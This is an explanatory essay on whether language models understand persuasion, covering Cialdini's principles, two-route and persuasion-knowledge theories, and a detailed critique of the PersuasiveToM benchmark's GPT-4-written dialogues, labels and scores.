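# Do Language Models Understand Persuasion?

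## What understanding persuasion involves

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes, wants or does through communication. Advertisers, doctors, canvassers and children all do it, and so now do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes these models as systems that learn to predict how people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words of text, and that developers have more recently trained to draw particular reactions from users. It is hard to say whether such a system understands persuasion, partly because "understanding persuasion" covers several abilities, and a person or a program can have some of them without the others.

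### Five abilities in one sales pitch

Suppose a customer is looking at a dehumidifier, and a salesperson says, "Only two left, and your neighbour bought one." The salesperson, who is trying to change the customer's mind, is the persuader, and the customer is the target.

Anyone who has read a little about selling can name the kind of appeal in each half of that sentence. "Only two left" is an appeal to scarcity, and "your neighbour bought one" is an appeal to consensus, or what other people do. Researchers call a recognisable way of trying to persuade a strategy or a tactic, and naming one takes little more than attention to the words. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) divides successful persuasion into the persuader's act and its uptake by the target, and tries to detect only the act. The human annotators for *Measuring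 and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) also judged whether a text was meant to persuade, regardless of whether it persuaded them.

Understanding persuasion also involves reading the persuader's intention, which here means the effect the persuader wants a particular utterance to have on the target's mind. The salesperson obviously wants a sale, but the remark about the neighbour may be meant to reassure the customer that somebody sensible has already tried the machine, or to sting a little if the customer and the neighbour compete over everything. A reader can label the remark "consensus" without knowing which effect the salesperson intended.

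Someone who reads the intention correctly may still be unable to predict whether the line will work. The customer may have heard "only two left" in this shop every week since March. Scarcity can even backfire. *Research on the negative effect of product scarcity appeals* reports that such appeals can lower people's intention to buy green products. The effect of consensus also depends on whose behaviour is cited. In *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini (2001) recounts a 1960s experiment in which researchers asked New Yorkers to return a lost wallet. People were highly likely to try if they learned that another New Yorker had already tried, but learning that a foreigner had tried made no difference. So to predict whether the customer will buy the dehumidifier, one has to know whether they see the neighbour as similar to themselves, which the sentence alone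 doesn't show.

Understanding persuasion also involves choosing a tactic for a particular person. Someone might predict that a sales line will fail but be unable to think of a better one. To find one, the persuader has to weigh points that nobody has raised yet, such as the warranty, the noise level or the mould behind the wardrobe, against what this customer cares about. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of persuading someone to adopt a vegan diet, where it helps to know whether the person values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking.

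Persuaders often don't know enough about the target at the start, so they have to plan what to find out, what to ask, what to say first and what to hold back. A salesperson who always picks the best next line can still plan badly. Saying "only two left" might be the most persuasive way to open, but it can lose the sale minutes later when a colleague brings out a third box. Moore and colleagues use the term "planning theory of mind" for the ability to plan changes to another person's mind using a causal model of how it works.

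Someone who can plan how to persuade a person may not be able to name the techniques involved. Cialdini remarks that born persuaders are often unable to account for their skill or to pass it on. A salesperson who has tried a thousand lines may know which one will work on a tired parent without ever having heard the word "consensus". Success at persuading people is therefore weak evidence of being able to explain it, and vice versa.

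### Cialdini's six principles

Most of the labels researchers give persuasion tactics come directly or indirectly from psychology, and Cialdini's six principles of influence are the best-known set. He says that the principles appeal to a limited number of deep-rooted human drives and that anyone can learn to use them. The table lists his principle of "social proof" as consensus.

| Principle | The idea | An example from Cialdini |
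|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People repay what they receive | A veterans' charity enclosed free address labels with its appeal, and the response rate rose from 18% to 35% |
| Scarcity | People want more of what they can have less of | Wholesale beef buyers more than doubled their orders on hearing that foreign beef would soon run short |
| Consensus | People follow others like themselves | The longer the list of neighbours who had already given, the likelier a household was to donate |
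| Authority | People defer to experts | A hospital put its physical therapists' diplomas on the wall, and patients' compliance with exercises rose 34% |
| Commitment and consistency | People stick to what they have said or done | 92% of residents who had signed a petition for a disabled people's recreation centre later gave money to a related collection, against just over half of those nobody had asked to sign |
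| Liking | People agree with those they like | Guests' fondness for the hostess of a Tupperware party weighed twice as heavily in their purchases as their regard for the products |

*The Science of Persuasion*, a page on Cialdini's website Influence at Work, adds a seventh principle, unity, to Cialdini's original six principles of persuasion, but research on language models mostly uses the original six.

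Cialdini's examples deserve some caution because he was writing for managers and picked cases where the principle worked. He describes no comparison group for the therapists' diplomas, so something else at the hospital may have helped. The cases show that each principle can influence people, but not how often it does or which people it influences. The wallet experiment suggests that this varies a good deal with the details.

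### Two routes to a changed mind

By the 1970s, psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion, but the results didn't fit together. Nearly every factor they had studied increased persuasion in some situations, reduced it in others and had no effect in still others. Even an expert source, which one would expect to help, sometimes made a message less convincing. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) offered a theory to reconcile these results.

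Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the arguments relevant to an issue, which varies along a continuum. When elaboration is high, persuasion takes the central route, and the person weighs the merits of the arguments. When it is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route, and the person is persuaded by a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. In their example, a Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks a tax return under the new rules, while another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible.

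Which route a person takes depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the topic affects the person directly, and ability falls when the person is distracted or knows little about the subject. According to the model, attitudes changed through the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and are a better guide to later behaviour. In the appliance shop, a customer with a free afternoon and a wet basement will probably want to know how many litres the machine extracts in a day. A customer distracted by a toddler may buy on hearing that only two are left, and may later return the machine.

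The name of a tactic isn't enough to tell whether it persuades by the central or the peripheral route, because that can depend on the target. *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasive Strategies in Good-faith Textual Requests* (2021) sorts tactics roughly along these lines. It puts commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity among the tactics that let people decide by a simple rule, and credibility, evidence and impact among those that make people evaluate what they hear. Petty and Cacioppo, however, list expert sources among the peripheral cues, which seems to put credibility in the other group. The two classifications can both be right, because one of the seven postulates of Petty and Cacioppo's theory is that the same factor can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how hard the target thinks. For example, "Your neighbour bought one" is a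 cue for the parent with the toddler, but decent evidence for a customer whose neighbour is a plumber with an identical basement.

The elaboration likelihood model is so flexible that researchers can fit it to almost any result after the fact unless they separately measure how hard people were thinking. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* discusses it alongside two rivals: the heuristic-systematic model, in which careful and shallow processing can run at the same time, and the Unimodel, in which a single process handles both arguments and cues. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) ranks the two-route accounts, the elaboration likelihood and heuristic-systematic models, as the most popular psychological approaches to how users process what conversational agents tell them. A language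 model that can recite the two routes has therefore learned a leading theory that psychologists still dispute.

### What targets know about persuaders

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. They called this persuasion knowledge. According to *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying*, it includes beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, whether those tactics are effective and fair, and how one copes with them.

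A message can change meaning when its target recognises a tactic in it. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a sanitary inspection grade. A reader who isn't thinking about persuasion takes the gap for an oversight or a glitch, but one who has considered why a restaurant might leave the grade out may suspect something sinister. Similarly, a customer who recognises "only two left" as a sales line takes it as information about the salesperson rather than the stock.

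Some targets then resist, and others reinterpret the message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that recognising an attempt to persuade often triggers central-route thinking, which connects Friestad and Wright's model to Petty and Cacioppo's. Predicting a message's effect therefore requires knowing what the target thinks about dehumidifiers and guessing what the target thinks the persuader is trying to do.

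### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Guesses of this kind draw on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. The classic measure is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is gone. The tester then asks a child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. A young child who says "the box" has failed to separate Sally's belief from where the marble actually is.

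This test has limits as a measure of what persuasion requires. Moore and colleagues point out that one can answer correctly without attributing any belief to Sally, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, object that the question is about where an object is, while social life depends on attitudes that shift as people talk.

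Yu and colleagues use the belief-desire-intention scheme for persuasive dialogue, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief is a view about how things are, and it can be true or false. A desire is a motivational state that pushes a person towards something without committing them to it. It can be fulfilled or unfulfilled, but it can't be false. An intention is a deliberate commitment to pursue a goal, based on beliefs and desires.

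The customer, say, believes that the basement is only slightly damp, wants a quiet house and intends to go home and think it over. The salesperson wants a sale, believes that the customer is wavering and intends "only two left" to make going home feel risky. Separating beliefs, desires and intentions makes it easier to distinguish the ways the line can fail. The customer may not believe it, or may believe it and still not want a machine that hums all night. The persuader's desire also usually stays the same through a conversation while the target's changes, an asymmetry that Yu and colleagues build on.

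### How researchers score the answers

Much of the evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Researchers put the same questions to many models and score the answers in the same way so that they can compare the results. In a benchmark on persuasion, the model usually reads a dialogue between other people and answers questions about it. This tests naming, reading and predicting quite well, but it tests planning badly because the model never has to find anything out by asking. Researchers often run the questions a second time with chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, to see whether the extra reasoning helps.

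Where the only standard is human judgement, researchers need to know how far two judges agree, whether both are people or one is a model. The raw percentage can mislead, because judges who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

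Two judges might mark 100 sales lines as "scarcity" or "not scarcity" and agree on 90 of them. If each judge labels half the lines "scarcity", chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.8, which is high. If each judge instead labels only five lines "scarcity", and they have none of those lines in common, they still agree on 90 lines, but chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero.

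### Two readings of "understand"

Most of the disagreement over whether language models understand persuasion comes from different meanings of "understand". In one sense, a system understands persuasion if it performs reliably across varied cases, including cases unlike any it has seen before. In another, it must have a causal model of which belief or desire a message changes and how that change leads to action. Moore and colleagues draw a similar distinction within theory of mind. They call it associative when it maps cues about mental states to the behaviour that tends to follow, and causal when it treats mental states as causes of that behaviour.

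If the customer in the shop example walks past an open stockroom door and sees forty dehumidifiers, a system with a causal model can work out that "Only two left" will fail. The line works by making the customer believe that stock is low, and this customer has seen that it isn't. The system can also work out that the customer will probably trust the salesperson less. A system that has only learned that such lines tend to go with purchases may still predict a purchase.

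A system that has come across many similar cases may handle a new one without a causal model of the situation, which makes the two readings hard to separate by testing. Someone who favours the performance reading can say that nothing more should be required of a system once it copes with every twist anybody thinks of. But no test covers every twist, and language models have read so much, including a great deal of persuasive writing and advice on how to persuade, that nobody can be sure which cases are new to them. The obvious check is to alter familiar tests. Moore and colleagues report that language models answered written versions of the false-belief test correctly, but that later studies found inconsistent performance when researchers changed the stories slightly. Those researchers took this as a sign that the answers did not rest on robust causal models. The result also counts against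 the models on the performance reading, since an ability that a small rewording can upset is not reliable.

Success at changing people's minds doesn't show which reading is correct. Moore and colleagues argue that a persuader in an open conversation can succeed with memorised arguments, stock rhetoric or facts that the target hadn't heard, without ever considering what the target thinks.

These questions are related to an older dispute about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen report that some philosophers think the models have the right causal and historical links to the world, while others think they learn only patterns in the form of language, without the contact with meaning that a belief requires. Researchers can test for reliable performance and look for signs of a causal model without settling that dispute. The dispute is harder to set aside when they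 study manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits the target's judgement, because some definitions require the manipulator to intend it.

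## The benchmark that found a gap: PersuasiveToM

PersuasiveToM is a set of nearly 19,000 multiple-choice questions about what two people are thinking while one tries to persuade the other. Yu and colleagues tested eight language models on the questions and gave a sample of them to three graduate students. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that did best on most of the questions, judged whether a persuasive strategy was effective almost as accurately as the students did (97.6% compared with 97.8%). On questions about the persuader's intention, it scored 46.0%, while the students scored 78.0%.

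Taken at face value, those scores suggest a system that can tell whether a sales line will work but often can't identify its purpose. However, both scores depend on how Yu and colleagues built the questions and where the conversations came from.

### Dialogues written by GPT-4

Yu and colleagues took the conversations in PersuasiveToM from DailyPersuasion, a collection of about 76,000 dialogues that Jin, Ren and colleagues generated with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, in *Persuading across Diverse Domains* (2024). Collections of real persuasive conversations are small and narrow. PersuasionForGood, for instance, has about 1,000 conversations, and in all of them one person asks another to donate to charity. Jin and colleagues wanted many more topics, and they point out how hard it would be to recruit, say, a father who is trying to talk his rebellious daughter out of fights at school.

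The process began with 128 topic keywords. GPT-4 helped expand the list to 580, then turned single keywords and pairs of keywords into 13,000 scenarios, each with a background and a goal. For each scenario, it wrote about fifty possible strategies, such as "Share personal experience" or "Suggest trying once". Finally, it wrote the dialogues. Before each of the persuader's lines, it had to write a short analysis of the target's state of mind and name the strategy the line would use.

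Jin and colleagues had tried letting GPT-4 play the two parts separately, but it played a rebellious daughter poorly and could reply that it was an AI assistant and did not get into conflicts. It did better when they asked it to narrate the whole conversation as a third-person story. Annotators found 96% of a sample of these stories natural and true to the scenario, compared with 84% of the role-played dialogues.

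The drawback is that GPT-4 controlled both the persuader and the target, so it could give the target whatever objection suited the persuader's next line. The instructions encouraged this by describing a good target as one who guides the persuader towards excellent speech. They also contain a slot named "success_or_not", apparently for a rule about how the attempt turns out. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind*, generated an alternative set of dialogues using separate agents that do not disclose their information to each other.

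In most DailyPersuasion dialogues, the persuader succeeds. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used these dialogues to study how persuasion unfolds over a conversation, and found that the target usually gives in during the last turn or two. In the human conversations of PersuasionForGood, the moment of persuasion was spread more evenly over the middle. Failures were so rare in both collections that Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write more of them.

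The dialogues become fairly predictable after three or four, and one that Jin and colleagues print in full is typical. David wants his colleague Emily to plan a project before they start. He mentions his own experience, tells her that a minute of planning can save ten minutes of work, suggests a one-day trial, and offers to help. Emily is impatient at first, then unconvinced, then calls the trial a fair compromise, and finally thanks David for being supportive.

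### The questions and the scores

Yu and colleagues picked 15 dialogues from each of DailyPersuasion's 35 domains, for a total of 525 dialogues of about five exchanges each. In the labeled example they print, Bob wants Alice to join a botanical garden tour, but Alice would rather go shopping.

Each exchange can produce eight questions. Three are about Bob: whether he wants the tour to happen, what he thinks Alice's attitude is, and what he intends by the line he just spoke. Three parallel questions are about Alice, whose desire to join can be "likely", "neutral" or "not likely". The other two are about which strategy Bob will use next and whether it is effective.

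The eight models date from 2023 and 2024. Five are small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other three are the larger open model Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the lowest and highest scores among the eight models without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Question | Chance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with chain of thought | Students | All eight models |
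|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 50.0 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 58.8–98.8 |
| Persuader's belief | 25.0 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 92.3 | 66.3–89.5 |
| Persuader's intention | 16.7 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 78.0 | 39.9–46.0 |
| Target's desire | 33.3 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 50.1–71.5 |
| Target's belief | 25.0 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 87.9 | 64.1–80.0 |
| Target's intention | 25.0 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 94.5 | 82.3–88.8 |
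| Next strategy | 25.0 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 86.8 | 58.9–73.0 |
| Judging the strategy | 50.0 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 56.9–97.6 |

Asking the models to reason step by step helped most of them predict the next strategy. On other tasks, it helped some models and hurt others.

The students were three computer scientists who worked through 50 dialogues. Yu and colleagues scored their majority vote, picking one of the answers at random when all three disagreed. A vote tends to cancel out one person's slips, an advantage the models did not have. The sample was also small. Most of the students' percentages match fractions of 91 (71 out of 91, for example, is 78.02%), so they may have answered about 91 questions of each type. If so, that 78% could be off by eight or nine points either way. The 32-point gap on the persuader's intention is too big to be sampling error, but the gaps of three or four points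 elsewhere in the table could be.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced most of the official answers. Three graduate students first annotated 25 dialogues for the target's desire and the persuader's intention. Yu and colleagues then wrote a prompt with worked examples and had DeepSeek-V3 label the rest. To check the labels, they measured agreement on 100 dialogues using Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. It was 0.76 for desire and 0.78 for intention, which is good agreement, though careful judges would still differ on a fair number of lines.

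### What the target wants

GPT-4o scored 50.1% on the target's desire, far below the students' 84.6% and the lowest of the eight models. Several much smaller models got about 70%, and GPT-4o rose to 68.7% when it reasoned step by step. It probably understood Alice no less well than a model with seven billion parameters did, and more likely drew the lines between "likely", "neutral" and "not likely" in different places from DeepSeek-V3.

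A sensible reader could easily give the same label to two of Alice's replies that the benchmark labels differently. After Bob's second attempt, Alice says the tour sounds interesting but may not be worth giving up shopping for, and the official answer is "neutral". After his third, she finds it intriguing but still wants to go shopping, and the official answer is "not likely".

Yu and colleagues also found that models usually recognised the target's refusal at the start and agreement at the end, but made errors in between, while the target was hesitating. This is a weakness for any system that has to respond to a wavering person, although the labels for hesitation are also the most open to dispute.

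Yu and colleagues counted the dialogues in which a model answered every question of a given type correctly, to test whether models could follow a target through a whole conversation.

| Every question about the target's... | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with chain of thought | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| desire | 19.4% | 6.6% | 61.1% |
| belief | 36.2% | 45.4% | 55.6% |
| intention | 65.7% | 62.0% | 81.8% |

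PersuasiveToM concludes that models fully understand only a small portion of the dialogues. This is partly because a model has to answer every question about a dialogue correctly, which is harder than answering one. GPT-4o answered 80% of the belief questions correctly, and each dialogue has about 4.9 of them. If its errors fell at random, it would get all of them right in about 0.80^4.9, or a third, of the dialogues. The actual figure was 36%. The same calculation for the target's intention gives 63%, and the actual figure was 66%. For belief and intention, then, scoring whole dialogues adds little to the ordinary scores.

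The desire questions were different. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting got 68.7% of them right. If its errors had been random, it would have answered every desire question correctly in about 17% of dialogues, but it did so in only 6.6%. Its errors must have been spread out, with one or two in almost every dialogue, which fits the finding that models make mistakes at the hesitant stage in the middle. Chain-of-thought prompting gave GPT-4o many more correct answers on desire questions but far fewer dialogues without an error.

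The students' figures in this comparison are doubtful. Any share of fifty dialogues is an even whole-number percentage, but the unrounded figures are 61.11%, 55.56% and 81.82%. These would fit 11 out of 18, 10 out of 18 and 9 out of 11. If the samples were that small, the gap between 45% and 56% on belief means very little, although the gap on desire is large enough to matter even then.

The questions about belief and intention also have faults. For beliefs, Yu and colleagues adapted words for the speakers' tone from DailyPersuasion, so when one question asks what Alice thinks of Bob's attitude towards the tour, the right answer is "informative", which describes how he talks rather than whether he likes gardens. The three wrong options include one positive, one neutral and one negative word, so a model that recognises only the general mood can rule out two of the four choices. When models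 misjudged the persuader's belief, they more often chose the wrong word with the right mood, but when they misjudged the target's belief, they more often got the mood wrong.

For the target's intention, DeepSeek-V3 had to extract the right answer from a sentence describing what the target wanted, then invent three wrong options. The examples in its prompt look like the analyses GPT-4 wrote on the persuader's behalf, such as one that starts with Oliver's worry about failure and goes on to a plan for easing it. The right answer is therefore whatever the persuader thought the target had in mind. This needn't be an intention. One official answer is that a man named James is more open to the idea. In the example DeepSeek-V3 had to imitate, one of the wrong options is that James is concerned about disruptions, although the accompanying analysis mentions addressing "any concerns about disruptions".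 A model that picked this option would be marked wrong for an answer that may well be true.

### What the persuader intends

All eight models did badly on the persuader's intention. For this question, Yu and colleagues turned each of Cialdini's six principles into an answer option:

| Principle | Intention offered as an answer |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Make the other person feel accepted through concessions, promises or benefits |
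| Scarcity | Make the other person feel that something is unique or scarce |
| Consensus | Refer to what other people are doing or have bought |
| Authority | Demonstrate expertise and show authority |
| Commitment and consistency | Encourage the other person to take a first step and be consistent |
| Liking | Praise the other person or find something in common |

Only some of these options describe an effect on the target's mind. "Referring to what other people are doing" describes the persuader's action, but not what the target should think or feel as a result. The answer would be the same whether the salesperson says "your neighbour bought one" to reassure the customer or to make the customer feel bad. So the question is closer to naming a tactic than its title suggests, and a low score is weaker evidence that models can't infer what persuaders want.

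The options also leave no obvious place for plain reasons. Suppose the salesperson had said that the dehumidifier extracts twelve litres of water a day. That statement involves no scarcity, no other people and no compliment. One could stretch "authority" or "benefits" to cover it, but the natural description is that the salesperson is giving the customer a reason to buy.

Such lines are common in DailyPersuasion. GPT-4 devised its strategies from a guideline with eighteen pieces of advice, only five of which are named after Cialdini's principles. Others recommend logical arguments, rebuttals and weighing pros and cons. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 504 of the 525 dialogues with nine techniques of its own and classed 60.8% of the persuader's moves as "cognitive", meaning views, logic, information and examples. Half of those simply state an opinion,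 such as that an option is better for the listener, but arguments, information and examples still make up more than a quarter of all the moves. Some of these would fit one of the six options, since an example may describe what other people did and a fact may show expertise, but many would not. *ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues), a later benchmark, uses the central and peripheral routes of the elaboration likelihood model, which does account for arguments.

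When the models got the persuader's intention wrong, most of them tended to choose the option about "concessions, promises, or benefits". Yu and colleagues suspect that this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to shape how a model responds. They argue that such training tends to put safety and politeness first, so models may see concessions and benefits where the persuader intends something else. They also suggest that models may be unfamiliar with persuasion theory.

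The training explanation is plausible, but Yu and colleagues don't compare models before and after that stage, which would be the obvious test. The wording of the answer option offers a simpler explanation. Reciprocity depends on people feeling obliged to return a favour, but the option leaves out the obligation and adds "benefits", which covers almost any reason a persuader might give. When a line offers a plain reason and none of the six options is for plain reasons, a careful reader might well choose "benefits" too.

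### The trip to Bali

Yu and colleagues illustrate the error with a conversation about a holiday. Bob tells someone who loves Paris that he understands, but that Bali offers adventure as well. He says they could go rafting, hike to volcanoes and explore hidden waterfalls, and that the trip would leave them with unforgettable memories. GPT-4o's answer was that Bob wanted to make the other person feel accepted through concessions, promises or benefits. The official answer is that he wanted to make the experience seem unique or scarce.

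An annotator could reasonably choose the official answer if "unique" is the deciding word. Hidden waterfalls sound special, Paris has no volcanoes, and "unforgettable" suggests a trip unlike others.

But Bob doesn't present the Bali trip as scarce. He mentions no deadline or last seats on the plane, and he says that Bali "also" offers a thrilling adventure, which puts it beside Paris instead of making it one of a kind. GPT-4o's answer fits his words at least as well, because he opens with a concession that might make the other person feel accepted and then lists benefits. Both answers are poor under Cialdini's actual principles, since Bob is describing a nice holiday without giving anything that calls for repayment or pointing to a shortage. The example is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o misreads persuaders.

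It may also show how the labels came about. Yu and colleagues labeled the persuader's intentions by prompting DeepSeek-V3 with each utterance, the strategy GPT-4 had named for it, and worked examples of how the student annotators drew their distinctions. If GPT-4 had labeled Bob's speech with a strategy such as stressing unique experiences, scarcity would be the natural choice among the six intentions. The models taking the test saw the dialogue but not the strategy names or the worked examples.

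DeepSeek-V3, itself a language model, labelled the persuaders' intentions after being given examples to follow, and Yu and colleagues trusted its labels enough to use them as the answer key. This counts against the claim that language models can't recognise a persuader's intention. Giving GPT-4o the same examples and measuring how much its score improved would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing the labelling conventions.

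The scores suggest that the difficulty is a matter of convention. On most questions the models differed a good deal, and on the persuader's belief, for instance, they ranged from 66% to 89%. On the persuader's intention, all eight scored between 39.9% and 46.0%, and GPT-4o beat the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by less than half a point. Step-by-step reasoning left the range almost unchanged. If the difficulty lay in working out what Bob was trying to do, stronger models should do noticeably better., Because strong and weak models scored about the same, the problem looks more like a disagreement over what the options mean.

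The students' results are the best evidence on the other side. They saw the same prompts as the models and matched the official answers 78% of the time, which they couldn't have done if the labels were arbitrary. Yu and colleagues don't say whether these were the same three graduate students who annotated the first dialogues. If they were, they already knew the conventions. Otherwise, three people with no special training in persuasion picked up something all eight models missed, and at least part of the gap is real.

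### Choosing and judging a strategy

For questions about the persuader's next move, Yu and colleagues counted the strategy GPT-4 had written into the next turn as the right answer. The three wrong options were strategies from other turns of the same dialogue. GPT-4o chose the right answer 73.0% of the time, or 77.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 86.8% for the students.

That choice of wrong options makes the question easier than it sounds. David has four turns in his conversation with Emily, so the options in a question built this way would always be sharing past experience, citing data, suggesting a trial and offering support. Suppose Emily has just said that she's still not convinced, and the model has to predict what David will do next. He has already shared his experience and cited his data, and offering support makes most sense once she has agreed to something. A model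 can therefore pick the trial by ruling out what has already happened and knowing roughly how such conversations go, with very little thought about Emily.

By the last turn of a dialogue, every wrong option is a strategy that David has already used. Earlier turns leave more to decide because several strategies are still unused, but the model then has to guess their order, which may be arbitrary. David could reasonably have offered his help first, for example. The question doesn't test whether that would have worked better, because an answer is correct only if it matches what GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4o may have had a small advantage, since the same company made both models.

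The question has some value. When Alice repeats that she still wants to go shopping, Bob's next strategy is to suggest shopping afterwards, and a model that picks it has probably connected the offer with her objection. But a model can also answer correctly by eliminating other options or sensing where the story is going, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

The judgement questions, on which GPT-4o nearly matched the students, have a worse problem, which is that the right answer may always be that the strategy worked. Each question names a strategy the persuader used and asks whether it is effective, but the persuader nearly always wins in these dialogues. In the garden example, the official answer is "effective" for all three strategies, and Yu and colleagues describe no case in which the right answer is that a strategy failed. If there are none, a program that called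 every strategy effective would score 100% without reading the dialogue. Their question template has the word "not" in brackets before "effective", so some versions may be negative, but negating the question wouldn't make any of the strategies fail.

The pattern of scores fits this suspicion. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 58.8% on whether the persuader wants the thing they are arguing for, not far above a coin toss, but 96.4% on whether the persuader's strategy is effective. A model that often can't tell that Bob wants Alice to come to the garden is unlikely to be excellent at judging how to get her there, so its high score on strategy could easily come from a habit of saying yes. When Llama had to reason first, its strategy score fell to 77.3%, as one would expect if reasoning turned up objections that the answer key didn't allow for.

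One strategy in the garden conversation even seems to fail. After Bob's second attempt, the label for Alice's desire is "neutral", and the official answer is that mentioning the garden's history will be effective. Bob mentions it, but Alice replies that she still wants to go shopping, and her label drops to "not likely". The history may have helped in some slower way. But if an effective strategy is one that moves the target towards agreement, the benchmark's labels contradict its official answer.

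So GPT-4o's score of 97.6% and the students' 97.8% are very weak evidence of whether either can predict persuasion. A fair test would need many persuasion attempts that failed, preferably with real people, and later tests of prediction have tried to include them.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the same dialogues

The PersuasiveToM scores are out of date, since they describe models from 2023 and 2024. The closest thing to an update is from 2026, when Ma and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 100 of the dialogues. They used their own labels and didn't ask about the persuader's intention as Yu and colleagues define it, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't measure progress, though it does show how much the scores depend on the labels.

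GPT-5 scored 71.6% on identifying the target's desire, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.3%. Ma and colleagues labelled a target who voices only doubts as unwilling, one who voices only approval as willing, and one who voices both as hesitant. Doubts carry over from turn to turn until somebody addresses them, so a target who now sounds delighted still counts as hesitant if nobody answered an earlier worry about cost. The models had to choose between "unwilling", "uncertain" and "willing" without being told these rules. People also found the labelling hard. Ma and colleagues wrote a tutorial for their 23 volunteer annotators and tested them on 25 turns covering strategies, desires and beliefs, and 8 fell short of the 90% needed to pass.

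GPT-5 scored 22.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 20.7% on choosing the next strategy, far below GPT-4o's 73.0% on a different version of the task. GPT-4ochose among four specific moves from the same conversation, while the newer models chose among nine general techniques, such as giving an example or reflecting the target's feelings. GPT-4o-mini was tested on both versions, and scored 65.5% with the four moves and 27.1% with the nine techniques. Random guessing would score 25% with four options and 11% with nine, which explains only part of the drop. Yu and colleagues' four options seem to have helped the models a good deal.

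Low scores on the nine techniques don't show that GPT-5 is bad at persuasion either. The most common technique, expressing a view, makes up 29.7% of the labels across the whole collection, so a program that always gave that answer would probably have beaten GPT-5. Several techniques would be reasonable at many points in a conversation, but only the one in GPT-4's script counts as correct. The labels are also uncertain. Jaipersaud and colleagues sorted persuaders' strategies in PersuasionForGood into just three classes, appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, and found a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33 between GPT-4 and a human annotator.

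Ma and colleagues raised the scores by giving a model similar moments from the other 404 dialogues, with their labels. With this help Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, rose from 21.4% to 39.8% on the next strategy and from 50.4% to 72.8% on the target's desire, which put it ahead of GPT-5 on both. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning about mental states, which is how they present it. But the examples come from the same collection of GPT-4 stories, with labels that follow the same rules, so they also show the model what usually happens next in these stories and how the annotators chose between labels. For strategies, the method worked best when it gave the retrieved examples more weight than the model's own judgement.

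## Whether models lack persuasion theory

Yu and colleagues take the low scores on the persuader's intention as a sign that models have "a lack of proficiency in persuasive theory". In their appendix, where they discuss the Bali conversation, they are more careful and mention only a potential unfamiliarity with it. They didn't test what the models know about persuasion separately, so the claim is an inference from the scores, and it needs three premises:

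1. Language models misread what persuaders intend.
2. Reading a persuader's intention takes knowledge of persuasion theory.
3. Nothing else explains the errors.

Yu and colleagues don't lay the argument out this way, and they might well reject the last premise, since they offer a second explanation for the errors. But the conclusion depends on that premise, because if something else could have caused the same errors, we can't tell from the scores whether the models know the theory.

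A model could "lack" persuasion theory in three senses. It might be unable to state the theory, and answer wrongly when asked what reciprocity is. It might state the theory but be unable to apply it, like a student who has memorised the six principles for an exam but doesn't recognise reciprocity in a free cheese sample. Or it might not encode the theory, meaning that nothing in its internal processing distinguishes a line that appeals to scarcity from one that doesn't. A page of definitions would help a model that can't state the theory, but would do little for one that knows the definitions and can't use them.

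### Do models misread persuaders?

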